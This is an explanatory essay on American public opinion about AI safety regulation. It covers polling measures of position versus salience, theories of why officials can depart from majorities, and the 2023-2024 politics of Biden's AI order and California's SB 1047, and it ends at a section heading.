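# How much AI safety matters to American voters, and what that leaves officials free to say and do

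## How polls separate what people want from what they vote on

In American politics, AI safety means concern about dangerous or uncontrolled AI systems and about the rules their developers should follow. Pollsters have asked Americans about it regularly since 2023. Large majorities say they want safety rules even if development slows, yet few people name AI as the issue that matters most to them. A senator could conclude from the first finding alone that voters want a safety law, or from the second alone that opposing one carries no political risk and that competition with China can come first. Knowing what the polls measure helps in judging between these conclusions, because people can want something without voting on it, and pollsters have several ways of asking whether an issue affects someone's vote.

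Large majorities of Americans support AI safety rules even if they slow development. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults said AI developers should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% said they should not. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of adults in an earlier Gallup survey, including 79% of Republicans, would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% would put speed first.

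How pollsters describe the tradeoff matters, though. In a December 2025 Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Three months later, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was riskier: light regulation, or strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Light regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict regulation for 33%, and 23% were not sure. Some of the difference between the polls probably comes from "strict" sounding worse than "careful", and some from letting people say they were not sure. The evidence that most Americans prefer safety rules to speed is still much stronger than the evidence that most prefer them to staying ahead of China.

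Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both support for regulating AI and the priority Americans give the issue. Navigator, a progressive pollster, found in October that 66% want more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025. Americans also increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritize AI, but they still put it behind inflation and the economy. The size of that gap depends on the month and the question asked.

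### Position, salience, intensity and issue publics

An issue position is the side a person takes, here for or against safety rules. Quinnipiac's 86% measures only position. Salience is how much voters think about an issue and how much it affects what they do. Someone can believe that outside experts should test powerful AI models and never think about it when voting.

Intensity is how strongly a person holds a position. Pollsters measure it by offering graded answers. In a Quinnipiac University poll, for example, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Researchers can also look at what people do, such as giving money or writing to an official.

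An issue public is the minority who care enough about an issue to follow it and act on it. Its size can matter less than what its members do. In an explainer for Good Authority (2024), the political scientists Alex Kustov and James Dennison write that members of issue publics are more likely to turn out, to vote on their one issue and to donate. Their main American example is gun control, where polls show majority support for new measures and a smaller, more motivated group of opponents keeps blocking them. For AI safety, it would help to know how many people favor rules, how many of them would act on that view, and how many opponents would act on theirs.

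### What each kind of question picks up

The oldest measure of salience is the pick-one question. In the open-ended form, pollsters ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sort the answers into categories. In the other form, they read out a list and people choose one item. A list reminds people of issues they would not have brought up and keeps them from choosing any issue the pollster left off. The open-ended form avoids both effects, but a staff member has to decide whether "tech companies taking over" belongs under AI, corporate power or something else. Kustov and Dennison mention another complaint about the open-ended form, that people may answer with what they think others care about.

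Christopher Wlezien has a more basic objection. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, starts from a standard model in which voters like a candidate less the further the candidate stands from their own views. With the error term left out and distances treated as linear, voter $i$'s opinion of a candidate is

$$U_i = a + B \sum_j b_{ij}\,|S_{ij} - Q_j|$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the voter's position on issue $j$, $Q_j$ is the candidate's position, $B$ is negative, and $b_{ij}$ is the weight the voter gives that issue, with each voter's weights adding up to 1. The weight is what political scientists mean by importance. How bad a problem is, on the other hand, depends on the distance between what the voter wants and what the voter is getting from government or from life. A person who names the most important problem is reporting the issue on which weight *times* distance is largest.

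The issue a voter names to a pollster can differ from the one that matters most to her when she compares candidates. For example, a hypothetical voter might give AI safety a weight of 0.3 and inflation a weight of 0.2, and spread the rest over other issues. She thinks AI policy is slightly off (a distance of 1) and prices are badly off (a distance of 4). Multiplying weight by distance gives 0.3 for AI safety and 0.8 for inflation, so she tells the pollster "inflation", although AI safety has more weight in her choice of candidate.

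Because people may name only one problem, their answer also depends on what else is going wrong. Wlezien tested this on Gallup's American polls from 1973 to 2000. When the economy worsened, more people named the economy and fewer named defense or other domestic problems. The gains and losses almost exactly cancelled. Two simple indicators, one of economic conditions and one of hostility toward Russia, accounted for about 73% of the variation in economic mentions and about 68% of the variation in mentions of problems that were neither economic nor foreign. Changes in how important people consider an issue can explain at most the remaining variation, which also includes survey error.

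He also checked whether defense spending followed public opinion more closely in years when more people named defense as the top problem. Adding those mentions to his model did not improve it. A version of the measure with the influence of economic and security conditions removed did better, but its effect still fell just short of conventional significance (p = .07, one-tailed). This is limited evidence, covering one policy area over about two decades, but it does mean that a low pick-one number is not direct proof that officials can ignore an issue.

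Asking people about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not fix this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that answers to the two questions were nearly the same, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". A larger change of wording can matter more. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, found that few people mentioned global warming or the environment when asked the standard question, but that people expressed more concern about both when asked a new version.

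AI safety probably has the same problem as global warming, because the standard question is about "today" and much of what people fear from AI has not happened yet. So the pick-one question may well understate how much weight voters give AI safety. But that does not mean the weight is large, since a result of 2% is about equally consistent with a modest weight and a tiny one.

A top-three question, which lets people choose up to three issues, records concerns that rank just behind the first, so one dominant worry, such as a spike in prices, affects the results less. But it counts a distant third choice the same as a first, and a distant third choice may never affect a vote. The percentages can add up to 300, so they aren't directly comparable with results from a poll that asks people to pick one issue. The two are easy to confuse when headlines report both as the share who call AI a "top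 issue".

People who rate an issue's importance don't have to weigh it against anything else. As Kustov and Dennison point out, they can call every issue very important. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. The ratings also may not predict how people judge candidates. In *New Measures of Issue Salience*, Niemi and Bartels (1985) used questions from two national election surveys to test whether people, when judging candidates, gave more weight to the issues they had rated important. They found no evidence that people did, and later research has given the idea mixed support at best.

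Ratings are informative when people rate several goals side by side. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. These ratings help interpret the Quinnipiac poll, in which 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important but, as Claims Journal noted, it was unclear how they ranked that goal against safety. AP-NORC did not make people choose between the two goals either, but its ratings for them differ widely.

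A factor question names one issue and asks how much it counted in the respondent's vote. Surveys of people who have just voted often use this form. It is good at finding issues that mattered to many voters but were the main issue for few. But because the pollster raises the issue, respondents can easily agree afterwards that a serious-sounding topic was on their minds. An issue that a voter calls a "major factor" also may not have changed her vote. For example, a lifelong Democrat can say AI mattered a great deal in her decision to vote for another Democrat. The answer also doesn't show which policy the voter wants unless the pollster asks, since someone who wants fewer AI rules can call AI a factor too.

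Campaigns and advocacy groups like conditional vote questions, in which people say whether a candidate's stance would make them more or less likely to support that candidate. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a poll of registered voters five weeks before the midterms, has a headline result of this kind: 71% prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. This overstates the effect on votes because it isolates one stance from the candidate's party and everything else about the candidate. The same voters preferred a Democratic House to a Republican one by 51% to 39%, and probably few of the 39% would cross over because of AI guardrails alone. But the result does suggest that the candidate who supports stricter guardrails would gain if AI rules became a prominent difference between two otherwise similar candidates.

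The remaining measure is behavior, such as donating, volunteering or writing to a member of Congress. These actions take money or time, so they screen out people who were only being agreeable to an interviewer. They are the best available sign of an issue public, and officials can see them without commissioning a poll. But the people who act are unusual. One wealthy donor can outspend a hundred thousand worried voters, and an organized group can generate thousands of letters. This measure also misses people who quietly change their vote over AI.

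### One electorate, several numbers

An example shows how far these measures can differ without anyone contradicting themselves. All the figures in it are invented. Of 1,000 voters:

- 20 care about AI more than any other issue;
- 80 put something else first, mostly inflation or health care, and have AI second or third;
- 440 have AI further down, but say it counted at least somewhat when a pollster brings it up;
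- 460 say it did not count.

| Question to the same 1,000 voters | Who says AI | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which one issue matters most to you? | 20 | 2% |
| Which three issues matter most to you? | 20 + 80 | 10% |
| Was AI a factor in your vote? | 20 + 80 + 440 | 54% |

Suppose also that 800 of the 1,000 favor AI safety rules. Even if all 540 "factor" voters are among them, at least 260 people want the rules but say AI had no part in their vote. An advocate can truthfully report 80% or 54%, and an opponent 2%.

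If prices then settle down, inflation might drop from first to second place for 20 of the 80, with AI moving up to first. The pick-one result would double to 4% while the other two stayed the same, even though nobody cared more about AI than before. This illustrates Wlezien's point. Small results also vary by chance. A 2% result from 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 0.9 points either way, so a rise from 2% to 3% between two such polls may not reflect any change in opinion.

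### Why "AI" is not the same as AI safety

The discussion so far has treated AI as one issue, but it is several. Ortutay and Sanders quote a Minnesota truck driver, Ron Theusch, whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. If he told a pollster that his top issue was "AI", he would be counted with people who fear losing control of advanced systems and people who want faster development because of China. Job worries are common enough for this to matter. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

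A poll that lists "AI and data centers" as one issue groups together people who want quite different things. By September, 72% of Americans opposed a data center in their own community, but people who oppose one are mostly not thinking about dangerous models. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. After a June poll in Pennsylvania, the Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opposition was about noise, water and taxes, and about not understanding what the industry is. Moving a data center to the next county would satisfy some of these opponents without making models any safer, and a law on testing models would not lower electricity bills.

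Concerns about data centers and AI safety do overlap. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors AI safety rules, tested this in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when people could choose safety standards instead. So perhaps a third of the ban's supporters would have settled for standards. That estimate is likely too high, since adding almost any middle option draws people away from the ends.

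Bundled wording causes similar trouble even when a question mentions "safety" or "regulation". Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters want the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection", and Theusch could agree to that with only his job in mind. Gallup's 80% has a milder version of this flaw, because the question joins AI safety to data security, and a person who fears identity theft has good reason to say yes. Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards has less of this problem, but "safety" still covers more than one fear. When Quinnipiac asked what worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to do harm and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing harm.

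The share of people who name "AI" as their top issue is thus roughly an upper limit on the share whose top issue is AI safety. Even this limit can be slightly too low when the question is open-ended, because a voter who is afraid of AI-designed weapons may answer "national security".

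## Why officials can ignore a majority that does not vote on an issue

A politician can disagree with most voters on an issue and lose almost no votes, because each voter has one vote to cover dozens of issues and most voters also care which party wins. The simplest model of elections, which the economist Anthony Downs set out in 1957, doesn't account for this. In it, two candidates compete along a single scale and both end up close to the voter in the middle, so if 70% of voters want a rule, both candidates support it. Political scientists worked out how politicians can ignore a majority long before AI was an issue, mostly by studying gun control, state laws and the regulation of companies.

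### How many votes are at stake

A senator who opposes a popular rule loses the vote of someone who wants it only if that person finds out what she did, was otherwise going to vote for her, and cares enough to switch or stay home. She loses no additional votes from people who were already voting against her over another issue, such as abortion.

Suppose 70% of voters favor a rule and 20% oppose it, and that 1% of the supporters and 3% of the opponents would decide their vote on it. The shares of the electorate at stake are

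$$0.70 \times 0.01 = 0.7\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.20 \times 0.03 = 0.6\%$$

With 70% of voters in support and 20% opposed, supporters lead by 50 points. If 1% of supporters and 3% of opponents vote on the issue, that lead shrinks to a tenth of a point, or 0.7% of voters to 0.6%. Supporters outnumber opponents 3.5 to 1, so opponents cancel the majority if they are 3.5 times as likely to vote on the issue. If 4% of opponents vote on it, they lead by 0.8% to 0.7%.

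What voters know can tilt the balance further. In a district with 300,000 voters, those percentages come to 2,100 supporters and 1,800 opponents. If a quarter of the supporters learn how their representative voted, but three-quarters of the opponents do because an organization emails them about it, 525 supporters and 1,350 opponents would know. The representative would then have more to fear from the opponents, even though there are fewer of them.

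These figures are invented, and a politician would struggle to find the real ones. A poll of 1,000 people would include about seven of the supporters who vote on the issue and six of the opponents, far too few to show which group is larger. So politicians judge from what they can see, such as letters, donations and who turns up at meetings.

Opponents of a rule are often easier to organize than its supporters, for a reason the economist Mancur Olson gave in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a rule would cost a few companies a great deal and help millions of people slightly, each company has good reason to pay for a campaign against it, while each of the millions can leave the work to someone else. This doesn't hold for every issue (gun owners are a large group and still organize), but it applies to a lot of business regulation.

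When few votes are at stake on either side, a politician can follow party leaders, donors or her own judgment. She is as free to support the rule as to oppose it, so its opponents won't necessarily win. The issue's low priority among voters can explain why officials are able to put another goal first, such as competition with China, but not why they would choose that goal.

### Gun control: strong feelings and few letters

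The best-known evidence that one side of an issue can be more active than the other comes from surveys about gun permits. In a 1978 national survey, a majority favored a law requiring a police permit to buy a gun. Schuman and Presser (1981), in *The Attitude-Action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control*, found that opponents were much more likely than supporters to have written a letter about the issue or given money, even though supporters said they felt slightly more strongly. This contradicted the usual explanation for the lack of a law, which was that opponents felt more strongly.

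Among people who considered gun control most important, opponents were quite likely to act and supporters were not. Schuman and Presser thought this might be because the groups opposing gun control were better organized.

Schuman repeated the questions in 2011, and Contexts' *The Gun Control Paradox* gives the results. Of those surveyed, 57% supported permits and 43% opposed them. Supporters again said they felt more strongly, but 13% of opponents had both written to an official and given money, compared with 3% of supporters. These active opponents made up about 5.6% of everyone surveyed and the active supporters about 1.7%, so the minority had more than three times as many people who had done both. At the same rates of activity, active opponents would still have outnumbered active supporters if support had been 74%, as it was in the 2010 General Social Survey.

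The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main lobby for gun owners, probably accounts for some of this. Among opponents who had both written and donated, 34% were NRA members, compared with 4% of other opponents. These figures don't show how much of the activity the NRA caused, because people who are already active are more likely to join.

The gap was smaller when Pew Research Center (2017) asked people about contacting officials. Of those who wanted looser gun laws, 22% had contacted an official at some point, compared with 15% of those who wanted stricter laws. With a gap of that size, the larger side could still send more messages in total, depending on how much larger it is.

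These gun surveys support the claim that an organized minority can be much louder than a majority, but they give less support to the claim that more of the minority would change their votes. The 1978 and 2011 surveys also asked how important a congressional candidate's position on gun permits was to the respondent's vote. The political scientist John Sides, who graphed the answers for Washington Monthly, found opponents of permits only slightly ahead of supporters on this question, though they were far ahead on letters and donations. The importance question is weak evidence anyway, because such ratings are poor predictors of how people judge candidates.

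Supporters of gun permits said they cared a great deal about the issue, but they mostly did nothing about it. So a poll on another subject, such as AI, doesn't show that an issue public exists just because many people say they are "very concerned."

### How often policy follows the majority

If politicians could always ignore opinion on issues few people vote on, policy would follow opinion mainly on prominent issues. The evidence suggests that it does, though the pattern is weaker than one might expect from counting votes.

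In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the published research and coded each study for whether opinion affected policy. He concluded that the effect was substantial, larger on more salient issues, and still strong after researchers accounted for interest groups, parties and elites. This is evidence against the view that organized money simply cancels public opinion. But Burstein warned that the findings might not generalize far. Pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already in the news, so researchers know the least about obscure issues, where officials should find it easiest to ignore a majority.

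Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, compared public opinion with actual law on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. Few pollsters survey every state on every policy, so Lax and Phillips estimated opinion in each state from national surveys. They found that states were highly responsive, meaning they were much more likely to have a policy when more of their people wanted it. But state policies were congruent, meaning they matched what the majority wanted, only about half the time.

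Policy can respond to public opinion and still go against the majority in some states. If states adopted a rule only when support reached 75%, the states with the rule would be the ones where it is most popular, but every state with support between 50% and 75% would lack a rule that its majority wants.

*Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up that concentrates on immigration and health care, reports that Lax and Phillips found state policy more responsive to public opinion, and more often in line with the majority, on salient issues. The follow-up itself found that the gap between opinion and policy shrank somewhat over time on seven such issues, and that states were more likely to move toward the majority when it was lopsided. Neither comparison isolates the effect of salience. Prominent issues also tend to be easy for voters to understand, and politicians may have made them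 prominent.

Individual legislators match majority opinion a little more often than policy as a whole does. Matsusaka (2025) found that state legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time. Some of the difference probably comes from the other obstacles a bill faces besides a vote, such as committees, a second chamber and a governor's veto.

Popular policies often fail in American politics, even on issues voters care about, so the failure of a popular AI bill would be only weak evidence that low salience caused it. A change in how officials act when the issue's salience changes would be better evidence.

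Officials do at least seem to shift their attention when public concern changes. *Who Leads?*, a study of legislators' and voters' social media posts, describes earlier research on Gallup's question about the most important problem. That research found that on the economy, health, the environment and foreign trade, changes in the share of Americans naming the issue correlated strongly with changes in the share of congressional hearings about it, though holding a hearing is much easier than passing a law. Wlezien showed that the question is a poor measure of how voters weigh issues, but the answers do track what Congress spends time on.

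### Quiet politics

A company doesn't need more supporters or louder ones to get its way on an issue that nobody else is following. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls this "quiet politics". His 2011 book, *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. A hostile takeover is the purchase of a company against its managers' wishes. It can lead to mass layoffs, so the public has a lot at stake, but it rarely follows the rules on takeovers. Parties and legislatures mostly stayed out of the matter, and managers tended to get the rules they wanted.

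Legislators deferred to managers more because managers had the staff and knowledge to lobby on a technical subject than because they donated money. Governments also often hand such questions to expert committees, and companies supply many of the experts. On these questions, politicians hear mostly from people who understand the subject and have an interest in the outcome, whereas on guns they hear from angry citizens.

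Public attention can make such a majority harder to ignore. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, writes that voters influence governments "only when governments think voters are paying attention", and that news coverage is the main way for a side with less money to get that attention. Evidence from American lobbying is consistent with this. In a study described in American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The issues that unite American business are often prominent, which gives politicians a reason to resist business pressure.

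But business doesn't always lose when the public is paying attention. Swiss voters, who can decide national policy directly, approved limits on executive pay that business opposed. When they voted on an inheritance tax, business associations argued that it would kill small and medium-sized companies. The press picked up the argument, and the coverage helped turn opinion against the tax. Higher salience gives the public more influence, but it also gives a rule's opponents a larger audience, so even an 80% majority could shrink if it has barely heard the case against the rule.

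Culpepper adds that news coverage can discipline officials only if voters get roughly the same news, a condition that may be harder to meet now than it was in 2011. If each party's voters hear a different account of what a bill does, an issue can become very prominent without putting much pressure on officials to follow the overall majority.

### Politicians who misread their voters

A politician may also go against most voters because she is wrong about what they want, rather than because she knows and has decided it is safe to ignore them.

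Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, tested this by surveying American politicians. In October 2014, they sent their main survey to candidates for state legislatures, including sitting members, and about 1,800 (20.8%) responded. Each estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements on issues such as gun control and same-sex marriage. Broockman and Skovron then compared these estimates with answers to nearly identical questions in a survey of 56,200 members of the public.

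| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Legal same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |

A politician who wanted only to follow the voters could thus have opposed background checks in a district where more than 80% favored them. Politicians in both parties overestimated support for the conservative position on every issue in the main survey, though Republicans accounted for much of the error. Politicians in districts with more support for a policy did give higher estimates of it, so the guesses followed opinion without matching it, like the state laws that Lax and Phillips studied. Misperception may explain part of the mismatch between opinion and state law, but the two studies don't show how much.

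Broockman and Skovron suspect the error comes from which constituents contact politicians. In 2008, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. The largest error was on background checks, where gun-rights supporters are unusually well organized. This evidence is only suggestive, because politicians could also get their impressions from donors, talk radio or each other.

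Broockman and Skovron say the error could change in size or even reverse, for example if protests brought in different people, so its direction could easily be different on a new issue. Not every error leans right, either. The political scientist Alexander Furnas, interviewed for Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, found that unelected officials, lobbyists and media figures of all views overestimate how far the public agrees with them. On this account, someone who thinks AI rules are a mistake would tend to believe that voters think so too.

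A poll may change a politician's mind if she has misread her district, but it won't if she has already seen it and knows that few votes are at stake. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a single poll or a few dozen calls from constituents changed how legislators voted. If that holds more widely, modest organizing on the majority side could matter well before many people vote on the issue.

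### Latent opinion and the fear of blame

A count of the votes at stake on an issue includes only voters who care about it now. The political scientist V. O. Key thought that politicians worry more about voters who might care later. In *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), he used the term "latent opinion" for views that are inactive until an event or an opponent rouses them. Polls can't measure latent opinion well because respondents don't yet know what will anger them, so experienced politicians try to guess.

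R. Douglas Arnold made the idea more exact in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). He argued that before a vote, legislators consider both the people who are following the issue and the much larger number who are not. They ask what the second group would think if a challenger in the next election, an interest group or a journalist told them about the vote. Legislators have to expect that a few of these critics are looking for material to use against them.

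Arnold wrote that voters blame a legislator only if they notice a bad effect, connect it to something the government did, and connect that to something the legislator visibly did. He called this traceability. If a legislator cast a recorded vote against safety testing, a disaster that testing would have caught would be highly traceable to her, much more so than if the bill had quietly died in committee.

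The earlier example shows how much this can matter. In the district of 300,000, opposing the rule put 525 votes at risk and supporting it put 1,350 at risk. Now add a chance that a disaster or a well-funded challenger makes the issue prominent before the next election. In that case everyone learns how the representative voted, and 10% of the rule's supporters decide their vote on it, which is 21,000 people. If the chance is 5%, the expected number of votes at risk from opposing the rule is

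$$0.95 \times 525 + 0.05 \times 21{,}000 \approx 1{,}550$$

That is more than 1,350, so a cautious representative supports the rule even though hardly anyone votes on it today. The break-even chance is about 4%. This calculation holds the number of opponents fixed, although a public fight would probably mobilize some of them too. The answer depends heavily on a probability nobody knows, so two sensible legislators could disagree about it.

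Latent opinion is thus a serious objection to the claim that low salience leaves officials free, but it is very hard to test. A legislator who supports a rule because she fears future blame looks just like one who thinks the rule is a good idea. If a legislator opposes the rule, a defender of Key can always say that she thought the risk of a backlash was small.

Arnold's version is a little easier to test because he also predicts that legislators who want to go against the public will make their part hard to trace. They might put an unpopular measure in a large package, leave the decision to an agency, or avoid a recorded vote. They would have no reason to do this if they were sure nobody would ever care.

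### Talking like the majority

Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro doubt that politicians are trying to follow public opinion. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), they studied President Clinton's failed health care reform of 1993 and 1994 and the Republican Congress that followed. Politicians in both parties polled heavily, but mainly to find out how to sell policies they had already chosen for other reasons, including their own beliefs and the wishes of party activists and donors. Jacobs and Shapiro use the term "crafted talk" for promoting a chosen policy in words that poll well.

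Health care reform was about as salient as a domestic issue gets, so if politicians tried to lead opinion even there, low salience can't be the only reason they are free to depart from it. Jacobs and Shapiro accepted that politicians move closer to the public when an election is near, but argued that responsiveness had declined since the 1970s. Burstein, however, found no significant change over time in the research he reviewed. Two episodes can show that politicians sometimes behave this way, but not how often.

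Crafted talk also makes speeches poor evidence of responsiveness. An official who praises "safety" and "guardrails" may plan to support a strict law, a weak one, or a federal measure that blocks states from passing their own laws. One has to look at votes, signatures and the text of bills to tell which.

### What should happen if salience rises

These accounts are hard to tell apart while an issue is obscure, since most of them imply that officials can go against the majority. They differ more about what happens once voters start paying attention.

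| Account | While salience is low | If salience rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes at stake | Officials follow organized groups, their party or their own views | They move toward the majority, first in close races |
| Quiet politics | Officials defer to industry's expertise | Industry loses influence, unless it wins the public argument |
| Misperception | Officials guess from who contacts them | They move once supporters call or write, even if few votes change |
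| Latent opinion | Officials avoid visible votes against the majority | They change less, because they were already cautious |
| Crafted talk | Officials pursue their own goals | Their language changes a lot and policy changes little, except near elections |

The first row needs a qualification, because the result depends on whose interest rises. If the share voting on the issue doubles only among supporters, from 1% to 2%, the original example goes from 0.7% against 0.6% to 1.4% against 0.6%. If it doubles on both sides, the result is 1.4% against 1.2%, so the majority leads by only 0.2 percentage points even though the issue is twice as prominent.

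Timing helps to distinguish the first account, based on the number of votes at stake, from latent opinion. If officials became careful about AI while almost nobody was voting on it, that would count in favor of Key and Arnold. If they openly opposed safety rules in those years and changed their positions only after voters began to care, that would count in favor of the first account. If officials changed their speeches but not their votes or bills, that would fit Jacobs and Shapiro, though it could also be an early stage of a real change, since legislation takes longer than speeches.

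Under most of these accounts, officials respond to the part of an issue that voters are paying attention to, so anger about data centers alone would give officials little reason to require safety tests.

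## 2023 and 2024: wide support for AI rules and few votes at stake

In 2023 and 2024, most Americans told pollsters they supported rules for AI, but almost none mentioned AI when Gallup asked about the country's problems. In 2024, Donald Trump ran for president on a promise to repeal the main federal order on AI. That same year, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, although most polls found that Californians wanted it.

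### How rarely AI came up

Gallup had no category for AI in its monthly "most important problem" results. The closest was "advancement of computers/technology". Over the 17 months from September 2023 to January 2025, that category reached 1% twice, in March and April 2024. It got less than 0.5% in ten other months, and nobody named it in the remaining five (Gallup, *Environment*, 2024; *June Wave 1*, 2024; *Mood of the Nation*, 2025). By comparison, 28% named immigration in March 2024. Gallup interviews about 1,000 people each time, so 1% is around ten people, and some of them may have been thinking of social media.

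Gallup also lets people name more than one problem. The answers in these surveys added up to between 119% and 144%, so many people gave a second answer. It was hardly ever technology. Some people worried about AI may have said "jobs" or "national security" instead, but there is no way to tell how many.

Support for regulation was high in the same months. President Biden signed an executive order on October 30, 2023 that set standards for AI and put the riskiest commercial systems under government scrutiny. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled voters on the order and found that 69% supported it and 15% opposed it. Among Republicans, 64% supported it. In November, nobody in Gallup's sample named technology as a top problem.

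Pollsters mostly left AI off their lists of election issues. YouGov (2023) offered 15 issues in a summer survey for The Economist and left out AI. A year later, for *Economy Most Important Issue to 2024 Presidential Vote* (2024), Gallup asked registered voters how much each of 22 issues would influence their choice for president. The list included trade, relations with Russia and transgender rights, but not AI. These lists are weak evidence about voters, but they show that experienced pollsters didn't expect AI to decide many votes.

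Morning Consult did include AI in a poll of 2,203 adults at the end of October 2023. Axios' *Poll* (2023) reports that regulating AI ranked 11th out of 15 priorities. 27% called it a top priority and 33% an important but lower one, while 69% said they were concerned about AI's development. Axios concluded that Congress might put off decisions about regulation until after the 2024 election. AIPI, which wanted faster action, also described AI as "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

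### The 2024 presidential campaign

Trump began promising to cancel Biden's order soon after Biden signed it. In July 2024 the Republican Party put the promise in its platform, calling the order "dangerous" and saying it "hinders AI Innovation". According to Fortune (2024), Trump mentioned AI only once in his 92-minute convention speech, to say how much electricity it would need. His opponent, Vice President Kamala Harris, had a longer record on AI. She had presented Biden's order at a summit in London and rejected "the false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation.

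AI got some attention in the campaign. The law firm Mintz's *A Preview of AI Priorities Under the Next Presidential Administration* (2024) called the race the first presidential election in which both candidates had been vocal about their AI priorities. But investors seem to have cared most about the repeal promise. Fortune describes a podcast on which the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz explained why they supported Trump. Horowitz read the platform's promise aloud and approved of it, and both men had discussed their proposals with Trump over dinner. Andreessen worried that the United States would hamstring itself with regulation while China moved ahead, an early version of the competitiveness argument.

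Republican voters were less keen on repeal. AIPI asked nearly 1,000 people about Trump's AI plans in July, and only 43% of Republicans favored repealing the order, according to *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024). Just 3% of Trump voters wanted to remove all AI regulations. *GOP Base Remains Skeptical Toward AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2024) found delegates at the convention who wanted the next administration to deal with privacy, misinformation and the effects on workers.

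In the same AIPI poll, when people had to choose between keeping Americans safe from AI and keeping the country ahead of China, safety won by 15 points, with support from 48% of Trump voters and 48% of Biden voters. Another question offered a choice between secure models that would keep advanced AI from China and less secure models that might protect free speech, and people preferred the secure models by 43 points. The secure option in that question was also the one that countered China, so the two results don't really conflict. But they do show that a politician could find support for emphasizing either safety or countering China.

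No pollster seems to have asked whether Trump's repeal promise made people more or less likely to support him, so its effect on the vote is unknown. Gallup asked voters which candidate would better handle each of seven issues, but AI wasn't one of them. The promise probably moved very few votes either way. In the same Gallup survey, 52% called the economy extremely important to their vote, and Trump led Harris on it by nine points, so a small loss over AI would have been undetectable.

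### What SB 1047 would have done

SB 1047 is a better test, because Newsom had to decide on a specific bill and could see polls about it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. It covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, which was more than the estimated cost of any model known at the time.

Developers of such models would have had to test whether the models could cause critical harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack the power grid, and to put safeguards in place. They would also have needed a way to shut down models under their control, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, if the developer had ignored its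 own safety plan or fallen short of the industry's best practices. The bill also included a new state board, protection for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

California legislators supported the vetoed AI regulation bill by wide margins. The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1, and the final Assembly vote was 49 to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

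Opponents then concentrated on Newsom. The American Prospect reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist who was a friend of his, and that the startup investor Y Combinator lobbied formally in California for the first time, also through someone close to him. Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against it the next day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work.

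The industry was divided. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", and Elon Musk endorsed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers.

### Polls that described different bills

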